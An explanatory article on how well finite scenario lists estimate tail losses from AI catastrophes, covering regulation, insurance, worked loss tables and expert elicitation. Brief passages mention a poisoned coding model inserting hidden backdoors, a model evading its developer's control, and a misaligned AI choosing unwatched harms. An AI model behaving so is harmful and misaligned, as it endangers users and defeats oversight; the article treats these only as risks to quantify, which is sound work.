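# How reliable finite scenario sets are for estimating tail losses from rare AI catastrophes

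## What a scenario set is and what it is used to estimate

A scenario set is a finite list of possible harmful events, each with a probability and a loss. Insurers, banks and nuclear engineers use these lists to estimate losses too rare to show up in the historical record, and researchers have begun to do the same for artificial intelligence. They usually want to estimate a tail figure, which describes the rarest and largest losses, such as the amount that losses in a given year have only a 1% chance of exceeding. Because the list is short compared with the range of things that could go wrong, the estimate has some error, which is sometimes large.

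### Why the loss record is not enough

Most insurance does not need scenarios. In August 2026, the reinsurer Gen Re described a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 cyber policies. Each year about 2% of the policyholders have a contained incident, such as ransomware on one network or a lost device, which costs $250,000 on average. That comes to about 200 claims and $50 million in expected losses, and the insurer can take both numbers from its own records. Now suppose that developers at 4,000 of these firms use the same AI coding assistant, and someone poisons the underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event, so insurers can't calculate its frequency from past claims.

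As with the coding assistant, data on harm is scarce for much of AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, describes a shortage of data on harm directly traceable to AI, which makes risk models hard to test. It gives the lack of biological attacks in recent years as one partial exception, since this at least puts an upper limit on how frequent such attacks are.

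The losses may also arrive together. Many products run on a handful of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that a few companies train. A single failure in one of these models could cause thousands of losses at once among otherwise unrelated policyholders, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Such losses are more like those from terrorism or a pandemic than those from car accidents, which are mostly independent of one another.

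Nuclear engineers use fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of accidents that have not happened. The first large-scale use of these methods was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of component failures and human errors that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initial fault and works forward, through the success or failure of each safety system, to the possible outcomes. Engineers put a probability on each branch and combine them to estimate the probability of the accident. AI analysts have borrowed this approach, but it depends on knowing the ways a system can fail. The paper points out that engineers can specify and bound those for a reactor, but nobody can for a general-purpose AI system, because it operates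 in open-ended settings.

### Who asks for an estimate

Although the data are still lacking, the European Union's AI Act already requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly large-scale harm specific to those models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter was drafted by working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, sets out one way to comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose another. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

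A company that signs the Code commits to identifying the systemic risks from its model and writing scenarios for each. It must then do "systemic risk modelling", which the Code's glossary defines as specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate", and the estimate can be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate". The company must also apply a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and that margin may have to account for the historical accuracy of similar assessments, among other things. The company will struggle to justify the size of its margin if it cannot say how wrong its scenario estimate might be.

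California's legislators wrote a dollar figure into law. In Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

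- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from their internal use of such models, every three months by default. The definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum loss but no minimum probability, beyond requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

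Neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies a method for assessing risk. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, note that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that researchers haven't agreed on what it would be. In aviation, where the rules are more mature, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 aircraft-years. Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets a comparable limit for AI developers.

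Insurers need the tail-loss estimate for a more immediate reason, and in 2026 many of them would rather not hold the risk at all. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. It also counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for such exclusions during the year. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports 2,369 generative-AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest standard form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

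Insurers have filed exclusions for AI losses, but Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is still "silent", in policies that neither mention AI losses nor exclude them, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to leave those that impose the exclusions. Insurers therefore still carry a good deal of AI exposure that they never priced, and they would like to know how large their losses could be in a bad year.

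Insurance written specifically for AI exists, but CSIS puts the top limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is very little against a true catastrophe. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in its October 2026 filing to go public that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover such a catastrophe. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the passage.

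Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose passing the risk to investors through AI catastrophe bonds. Investors put up collateral, collect a yearly payment from the developer, and lose some or all of the collateral if a defined disaster occurs. The payment depends directly on the estimated tail loss. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year and add a risk premium of four to six times that, so the developer pays 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million, the total would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The 2% is Reti and Weil's own guess, not based on any loss record. If they had guessed 4% and kept the same multiples, the same $50 million would have supported half as much cover.

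Gen Re draws the opposite conclusion from the missing record. It argues that an insurer with no probability available should stop trying to price the far tail and cap it in the contract. In its example, each of the 4,000 affected policies has a $2 million limit, so the poisoned assistant could cost the insurer up to $8 billion. A special limit of $100,000 per policy for losses from shared software reduces that maximum to $400 million, whatever the probability. This is sound advice for an insurer, but a cap only changes who pays, and the damage above it still falls on the policyholders and their customers. A regulator still needs a probability to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and an investor needs one to decide what yield is enough on a catastrophe bond.

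### Risk as a set of triplets

The standard form for such an estimate comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

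R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The scenarios should not overlap, so that the same event never appears on two lines.

Kaplan and Garrick also answered the complaint that nobody can put a probability on something that has never happened. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, and argued that probability is the only tool left when there is too little data. They calibrated degrees of belief with a lottery. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is defined as the confidence a person has in drawing a number no higher than 632. By the same standard, someone who gives an AI disaster a yearly probability of 0.0009 is as confident that it will happen in a given year as they are of drawing one of nine marked coupons from a basket of 10,000.

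An analyst is entitled to write down a number on that basis, but the number may still be unreliable. As Gen Re points out, a model will return a figure whether or not anyone has grounds for it.

### A seven-scenario example

An invented example of a scenario set lists seven AI scenarios for the whole world, at most one of which happens in any year. The scenarios are numbered rather than described because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what happens in them. Scenario 1 could be a faulty update to a popular AI agent that stops work at several thousand firms for a few days, and scenario 7 could be an AI-run attack that leaves several countries without electricity for weeks.

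| Scenario | Annual probability | Loss ($ billion) | Probability of a larger loss | Probability × loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.0889 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.0389 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.0189 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.0089 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 50 | 0.0039 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 200 | 0.0009 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.1889 | | | 2.40 |

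The probabilities add up to 0.1889, which leaves a probability of 0.8111 that the year passes with no loss. The last column adds up to the expected annual loss of $2.4 billion, which is the average over all possible years weighted by their probabilities. Scenario 7, which on these numbers happens about once in 1,100 years, accounts for $0.9 billion of that loss, or 37.5%. Scenarios 6 and 7 together account for 62.5%.

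The table also shows why waiting for data would not help much. Suppose its seven rows were exactly right, and an analyst who had never seen them recorded losses for ten years. There is about a 96% chance that neither scenario 6 nor scenario 7 would happen in that time. Without them, the recorded losses would average around $0.9 billion a year, against a true expected loss of $2.4 billion, and the analyst would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

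### From the list to a tail figure

The loss distribution gives the probability of each possible total loss over a stated period, here one year. Paté-Cornell (2025), a specialist in engineering risk, treats such a distribution as the description of the risk. For the seven scenarios, it consists of the second and third columns of the table plus the 0.8111 chance of no loss. The tail is the part with the rarest and largest losses, here the bottom few rows.

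The fourth column gives the exceedance probability, the probability that the year's loss is greater than a given amount. For instance, the chance of losing more than $20 billion is 0.005 + 0.003 + 0.0009 = 0.0089. (Kaplan and Garrick include the scenario's own probability in the sum, which gives the chance of a loss at least that large.) Murray and colleagues say that a risk model should support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", which is an exceedance probability.

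These probabilities form a descending staircase when plotted against the loss, flat between scenarios and dropping at each one. Real losses are not limited to these seven sizes. Kaplan and Garrick point out that an entry such as "pipe break" on a reactor engineer's list is a category, covering breaks of many sizes with slightly different damage. They conclude that the staircase is a discrete approximation to a continuous curve.

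The approximation can matter a lot at the steps. Suppose that every loss in the table is property damage from the kinds of conduct that SB 53 covers. The annual chance of exceeding the law's $1 billion threshold is then 8.89%, because scenario 1 is exactly $1 billion and does not count. If the analyst had put that loss at $1.1 billion, which is essentially the same judgement, the chance would be 18.89%.

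Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the year's loss exceeds with no more than a chosen probability. For the 99% VaR, that probability is 1%, or one year in 100, and in the table the amount is $20 billion. Expected shortfall, also known as conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss over a chosen worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. If the loss in scenario 7 were $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, expected shortfall would rise steeply, but the 99% VaR would stay at $20 billion because it doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are.

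The expected loss is a poor substitute for any of these. Scenarios 3 and 4 each contribute $0.2 billion to it, yet a fund with $15 billion in reserve would survive only one of them. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with frequent small losses. They defined risk first as the whole curve and then as a family of curves, because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, though most people who commission an estimate still want one number.

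### Where the error comes from

Several kinds of error can separate that number from the truth:

- Omission error comes from harmful events that are not on the list: without scenario 7 the expected loss would be $1.5 billion, and nothing in the other six lines would give the gap away.
- Wrong inputs are mistaken probabilities or losses for events that are on the list, so that an analyst who should have given scenario 7 a probability of 0.0018 has understated the expected loss by $0.9 billion.
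- Discretisation error comes from replacing a continuous range of outcomes with a few fixed points, as in the $1 billion line above.
- Sampling error appears when analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a distribution by drawing many random outcomes from a model, and it shrinks as they draw more, which discretisation error does not.
- An unmodelled tail is whatever lies beyond the worst scenario, and the table gives a loss above $1 trillion a probability of exactly zero.

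Analysts can look for these errors by cross-checking the estimate against one from another method or team, or by validating all or part of it against observed events. Murray and colleagues give a simple example of validation: if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change, analysts should review the model. That works for the upper rows of a table like this one, but a lifetime of yearly figures would probably not reveal a tenfold error in Scenario 7.

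## Listing the scenarios and estimating what is missing

An event missing from the list counts as impossible in every later step. Analysts mostly build their lists by combining categories, tracing causes from a hazard to a harm, or writing narratives of how a disaster might unfold. All three methods miss some events. Comparing lists from teams that worked separately gives a rough idea of how much is missing.

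### Combining categories

In the SaferAI study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) wanted a short list of scenarios for the economic damage that attackers could do with the help of AI. They described each attack by its actor, target and vector (the method of attack). They did not treat the attacker's intent or the target's defences as separate categories, because both largely follow from the other three.

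They classified actors on a scale from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyist hackers) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). They took the targets from the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure and sorted the sectors into four groups. For vectors, they started with seven attack types from an earlier analysis of real incidents, then reworked them with cybersecurity experts because a type such as phishing is only one step in an attack.

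Categories like these multiply quickly. In the companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at 560, which is what five actor levels, seven vectors and 16 infrastructure sectors would give. Nobody can model 560 attacks in detail, so the team pruned. They favoured attacks with a long record, such as ransomware against companies. They removed combinations that they thought unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only attacks in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and they dropped near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remained:

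| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Financial and data-rich organisations | Social engineering and fraudulent business email |
| OC2 | Financial and data-rich organisations | Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords |
| OC2 | Financial and data-rich organisations | Phishing and password-stealing software, to sell access to others |
| OC3 | Financial and data-rich organisations | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
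| OC3 | Small enterprise | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large enterprise | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| OC5 | Defence, government and communications | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs so that the team could check whether AI helps attackers move up to larger, better-defended victims.

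These rules make sense for a study of existing cybercrime, but they are a problem for a tail estimate because they favor common events over the rare ones in the tail. In the seven-scenario example, an analyst who kept only the four most frequent scenarios would keep 95% of the total probability of a loss but only 27% of the expected loss.

The realism rule can also exclude scenarios that AI would make realistic. Hobbyists rarely attack power plants because they don't know how, and AI may change that. Murray and colleagues recognise this difficulty in the cyber study, using the example of unskilled hackers who target the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If there are no such attempts today, multiplying today's number by a relative increase still gives zero. They describe wholly novel threats as unknown unknowns that need a different approach.

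In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues admit a bias towards historically common scenarios. They report that experts suggested stranger ones, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with an AI worm. They think the bias may be justified over the next 12 months, because novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. That is plausible for the number of attacks, but much less so for the largest losses. The threats can also change a lot within 12 months. The study came out in December 2025, and by April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in leading banks to discuss the threats from a single new model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

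Unlike a brainstorm, a grid has the advantage of recording the combinations the analysts discarded. Someone estimating tail losses can sort them by the size of the possible loss and restore a few of the largest, however rare they seem. This only works within the chosen categories. If the grid classifies scenarios by type of human attacker, it leaves out those in which an AI system acts without one.

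### Tracing causes from hazard to harm

Once a scenario is on the list, analysts work out how it would happen, using fault trees, event trees or similar methods. SaferAI broke each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. If every step must succeed, the probability of the attack is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. If any one of several independent routes is enough, the probability of the attack is one minus the probability that they all fail.

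Analysts can also underestimate an attack's probability by overlooking a route, or overestimate it by overlooking an obstacle. Suppose an attacker can try two independent routes into a power company, with success probabilities of 30% and 20%. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%, but an analyst who never thought of the second route would write down 30%. If an attack needs three steps that each succeed half the time, its probability is 12.5%, but an analyst who overlooks one step would get 25%.

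The standard way to allow for forgotten routes is to add a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm happens in some way the model leaves out. In the power company example, a leak of 10% would raise the total from 44% to about 50%. Murray and colleagues set their leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledged that they had not covered every path.

Adding detail doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. As they point out, an expert who answers a broad question, such as whether a state could break into a given network, can draw on a general sense of how often such attacks succeed. If the analyst splits the question into specific routes, the estimate covers only the routes the analyst has named.

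Reviewers may not notice when a fault tree is missing a branch. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people judge trees that list the reasons a car might fail to start. They varied what the tree left out, how much detail it gave, and whether a cause appeared as one branch or two. If dead batteries account for a quarter of failed starts and a tree leaves them out, readers should raise the probability of causes outside the tree by 25 percentage points. The main finding was that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. Extra detail had small effects, and splitting a cause into two branches made people think it more important.

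People have far more experience with cars that won't start than with AI catastrophes, so there is little reason to expect reviewers of an AI scenario set to be better at noticing omissions. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch wrong probabilities, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a missing scenario. Deleting a few scenarios before review would test that.

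The finding about split branches also applies to SaferAI's nine scenarios, six of which involve financial and data-rich targets. That count partly reflects how finely the team divided the category, but a reader could easily take it as a sign that most of the danger lies there.

### Writing narratives

Insurers often start from a story instead. *Developing Scenarios for the Insurance Industry* (Strong, Carpenter and Ralph, 2020) describes an eight-step process. A team defines and researches the risk, outlines several candidate scenarios, and picks the ones that will best test the insurer. It expands these into full narratives, with triggers, a timeline, a location and people's responses, and only then works out the losses.

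Strong and her co-authors, writing for the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, warn against confusing "plausible" with "probable". A scenario is plausible if its audience finds it credible, and audiences differ. They also say that scenarios are not supposed to describe the future comprehensively. An incomplete set is fine for a stress test, which checks whether an insurer would survive a particular event. But an analyst who assigns probabilities to a handful of scenarios and adds them up is treating illustrations as a complete list.

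*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using narrative more systematically to anticipate AI catastrophes. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Some of the unimagined ones will eventually happen, but people can add them to the list beforehand by speculating. The opposite approach is to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible, which Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

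In the scheme proposed by Carpenter and his co-authors, an agency writes a detailed story and passes it to a separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurance companies. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency adds their figures to a running total, publishes the result and starts on the next story. Carpenter and his co-authors keep the two jobs separate so that underwriters can treat a frightening story sceptically and give it a very low probability if it deserves one. They also want each story to include a point where a different decision would have prevented the loss, because this helps with prevention as well as estimation.

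They then calculate how far off an analyst would be who skipped all of this. In their model, catastrophes of type k arrive at random, λₖ times a year on average, and cost ξₖ on average, so each type adds λₖ × ξₖ to the expected annual loss. The analyst who doesn't speculate still picks up some fraction πₖ of the imagined losses through casual thinking. Compared with the estimate from the full process, the error in this analyst's expected loss is:

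bias = Σ (πₖ − 1) × λₖ × ξₖ

The bias is negative whenever the analyst misses anything. Suppose that in the seven-scenario example, scenarios 1 to 5 resemble past events, while 6 and 7 are purely imagined. Scenarios 6 and 7 contribute $1.5 billion to the expected loss. If the analyst identifies a fifth of that through casual thinking, the bias is −0.8 × $1.5 billion, or −$1.2 billion, and the analyst reports an expected loss of $1.2 billion instead of $2.4 billion.

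The formula's result largely follows from how the paper sets up the problem. Carpenter and colleagues measure the bias against the speculating analyst's own estimate, since nobody knows the true figure, and when they add errors in the underwriters' loss figures, they assume that these average out to zero. Under those conditions, leaving out a positive loss has to make the total smaller. But if the underwriters put the rate of scenario 7 ten times too high, an analyst who ignored it would be closer to the truth. The paper does consider overanxious estimates, but it assumes that underwriters correct them by growing more sceptical as the imagined disaster gets larger, and real underwriters may not behave that way.

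The formula still helps in deciding where to look for missed scenarios, because each one matters in proportion to its rate times its loss. Speculation helps most in the early rounds if people who don't speculate formally gradually become aware of the same risks anyway.

Carpenter and his co-authors are open about other weaknesses:

- Attacks often come in clusters after someone discovers a new exploit, while catastrophes in the model arrive independently.
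- Narrators may keep producing variations on stories they already know, or favour dramatic ones.
- A misaligned AI system might choose harms that humans have not thought of and are not watching for, so the agency may need to keep some of its narratives private.
- An analyst who speculates regularly may become overconfident about how little is left to imagine.

The model also takes the unimagined remainder as given, so it offers no way to measure it.

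### The terrorism data call

Dark speculation was inspired by an exercise that the US Treasury runs with insurers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Under the Act, certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. In an annual data call, the Treasury asks these insurers, among other things, what they would lose in an invented attack.

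The first data call, in 2016, was voluntary (Insurance Journal, 2016). Since 2017 the Treasury has required answers from all but the smallest insurers. Carpenter and colleagues (2026) report that the response rate has been 90% or more and that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The Treasury has written a new loss scenario every year, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026).

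The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists hijack a cargo jet full of fuel and blow it up over a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. The explosion damages everything within 500 metres, including 11 data centres and an electrical substation. Insurers are to assume 100% property damage within 100 metres, 50% out to 300 metres and 25% beyond that. At the same time, malware disables a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, and the rest in equal parts after 36, 72 and 168 hours, for an average outage of about three days. Each insurer then estimates the losses under its own policies. The Treasury estimates that the whole form takes about 90 hours to complete.

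This detail lets an insurer check which customers are inside the blast radius or depend on the cloud provider. But the Treasury does not ask how likely the attack is, so the exercise produces only the scenario and the loss from Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, not the probability. An explosion at one address at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has practically no chance of happening exactly as described, so anyone who wanted a probability would first have to decide which wider class of attacks the scenario represents.

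The Treasury tells each insurer to assume the failure of whichever cloud provider would cost that insurer the most. A total across insurers may therefore combine outages at several companies and exceed the insured loss from any single outage. But the total also leaves out legal liability, regulatory fines and uninsured damage.

In the 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues urge the US government to set up a similar data call for AI catastrophes. They write that war games about AI already exist but don't produce systematic estimates of the losses. Insurers have the staff and models to produce such estimates, but Carpenter and colleagues doubt that the private sector would do so on the same scale by itself. In 2023, 57 underwriting firms took part in the scenario exercises at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, compared with an estimated 700 or more insurers in the Treasury's 2017 data call.

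They raise the objection that an AI catastrophe could be global, or could set off further catastrophes, and so be far too large for this format. They reply that much of the knowledge carries over, since insurers already study many of the same kinds of damage from other causes, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. The format has been used for large losses. One scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion, which is more than scenario 6 in the worked example but only a quarter of scenario 7.

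*Dark Speculation* also predicts that underwriting will calm exaggerated fears by playing down the least plausible catastrophes. The present data call can't do this, because nobody in it estimates plausibility. An AI version would have to ask about probability, as the paper proposes. It would also have to ask about total damage and not only insured damage, because otherwise an insurer that had excluded AI from its policies could truthfully report a projected loss close to zero.

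Even then, coverage would grow slowly. The Treasury has run 11 data calls in a decade, so in that time it has examined about as many attacks as SaferAI covered in one study.

### How many scenarios are missing

An analyst cannot tell from any of these methods when the list is long enough. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, can give a rough answer. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, putting it back, and checking what share of a second catch has tags. For scenarios, one team's list takes the place of the tagged fish, and a second team's list takes the place of the second catch.

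Suppose team A lists 30 scenarios and team B, working separately, lists 24, of which 12 are also on team A's list. Team B found 12 of team A's 30, or 40%. If B is just as likely to find a scenario that A missed, then B's 24 scenarios are about 40% of everything there is to find, and the total is 24 ÷ 0.4 = 60. As a formula:

total = (length of list A × length of list B) ÷ number shared = (30 × 24) ÷ 12 = 60

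Together the lists contain 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different scenarios, so about 18 are missing from both.

The estimate is sensitive to chance. If 10 scenarios had appeared on both lists, it would be 72, and if 15 had, it would be 48. It also depends on who decides which entries match. If one team writes "attack on the power grid" and the other writes "ransomware at an electricity company", someone has to judge whether they are the same scenario. The lists need the same level of detail before anyone compares them.

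A bigger problem is that the teams are rarely independent. Two groups of security experts will have read the same incident reports and absorbed the same famous disaster stories, so both will list the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are another 40 scenarios besides the 60 that either team could have thought of, and neither team could have thought of these. The lists and the overlap would be the same, and the formula would still give 60, but the number missing would be 58, not 18.

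Teams will share fewer blind spots if their backgrounds differ, and probably more if they get their ideas from the same language model. But the estimate will be far too high if the teams divide the work in advance, so that one covers cyberattacks and the other biology, because their lists will hardly overlap. For two teams with the same brief, it is safest to treat 60 as a rough minimum. A third team can test this estimate. If 18 of the 60 scenarios are still missing, about 6 of every 20 that the third team lists should be new. If 12 of 20 are new, the estimate was too low.

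The Good-Turing method estimates a related quantity, the probability that the next event will be of a type not yet on record. It needs only one set of records. The estimate is the number of types that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of records. Suppose a database holds 500 AI incidents, and 20 types of incident appear in it only once. If an analyst removes one record at random, there is a 20 in 500 chance, or 4%, that no other record of its type remains. The next incident relates to the full database in much the same way as the removed record relates to the other 499, so it also has about a 4% chance of being a new type.

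This is at least a probability, but it mostly describes small, frequent incidents, because most of the database consists of them. It also assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones, which is doubtful while AI systems are changing quickly. An analyst could apply the same formula to scenarios suggested by a large group of people, but the result would be the chance that the next suggestion is new, which depends on what people tend to think of and has no direct connection to what will happen.

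Capture-recapture estimates how many scenarios are missing, but not their probabilities or losses. Suppose a team has listed six of the seven scenarios in the worked example and correctly estimates that one is missing. If the missing one is scenario 1, the team has overlooked more than half of the yearly chance of a loss, but only 4% of the expected loss. If it is scenario 7, the team has overlooked 0.5% of the chance and 37.5% of the expected loss.

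An analyst who has listed 42 of an estimated 60 scenarios cannot correct for the missing ones by multiplying the total loss by 60/42. That would assume that the missing scenarios are like the listed ones on average, when they are probably missing because they are less familiar. The estimate of 18 missing scenarios is a good reason to add a row for "everything else" to the table, but somebody still has to judge its probability and loss.

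## Giving each scenario a probability and a loss

Few people can judge directly how likely an AI catastrophe is, so analysts usually split each scenario into smaller questions for experts to answer. The experts give ranges, and a simulation combines them into an estimate for the whole scenario. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but errors in their answers compound, and the estimate for a rare scenario can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

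### Splitting a scenario into parts

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often something starts the chain of events, the probability that the whole chain then happens, and the harm if it does. For cyberattacks, they split the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

The cyber study works through one scenario in detail. Criminal groups of about ten people break into small companies, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues began with a baseline, meaning the risk when attackers get no real help from AI:

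| Part of the scenario | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
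| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Getting the ransom paid | 15% | 30% | 50% |

The low and high figures are 5th and 95th percentiles, so the team gave the true value a 5% chance of being below the low figure and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Each percentage assumes the attacker has completed the earlier steps.

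The most likely values give 10 × 200 = 2,000 attempts a year. Multiplying the percentages down to "encrypting the files" gives 6.4%, or about 128 successful attacks. About 38 of those victims pay. The analyst calculates the annual loss by multiplying the number of successful attacks by the average damage, which includes ransoms and recovery costs.

The team had to estimate both numbers. For the number of groups, they assumed there were 700 ransomware crews worldwide and multiplied this by rough shares for crews that are the right size, target small companies, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws. This left about 10. For the number of attempts, they settled on 200 after making three estimates: 150 based on the hours of work an attack takes, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on how often a group would need to succeed to stay motivated.

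The figure of 350 attempts assumes that about 10% succeed. The table implies a success rate of 6.4%, which would give about 550 attempts, above the top of the team's own range. Inconsistencies like this are hard to avoid in a model with a dozen inputs, but readers can find them when a team publishes its calculations.

### Asking the experts

There is even less data on how AI changes these numbers. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the changes for the ransomware scenario. The experts imagined attackers with AI systems of different abilities, defined by the hardest task the AI could complete in one of two tests, Cybench or BountyBench. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

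The team used a form of Delphi study. Experts first answered each question separately, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then compared answers and discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, before answering again. Each expert had 50 questions to answer, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI ability, even though the team left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

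The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while that about probabilities stayed about the same. This may partly be because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 80% of the time, AI can add at most 20 percentage points, but one expert could expect twice as many attackers and another 50 times as many.

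In the workshop, some experts argued that AI would not bring in many new ransomware crews, because the hard part is getting accepted by a larger gang. The LockBit gang, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought newcomers could reuse old ransomware code instead of joining a gang. Disagreements like this matter a lot for a tail estimate, because the number of attackers and the damage per attack have no natural upper limit.

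The width of an expert's range did not reliably indicate how far to trust the best guess. Experts whose best guesses are far from everyone else's have good reason to give wide ranges, and some did. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. It averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The group average may also be wrong, so an expert who agrees with it is not necessarily accurate.

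### From ranges to a simulation

The team then turned each expert's answers into probability distributions. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities they used the PERT distribution, a version of the beta with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

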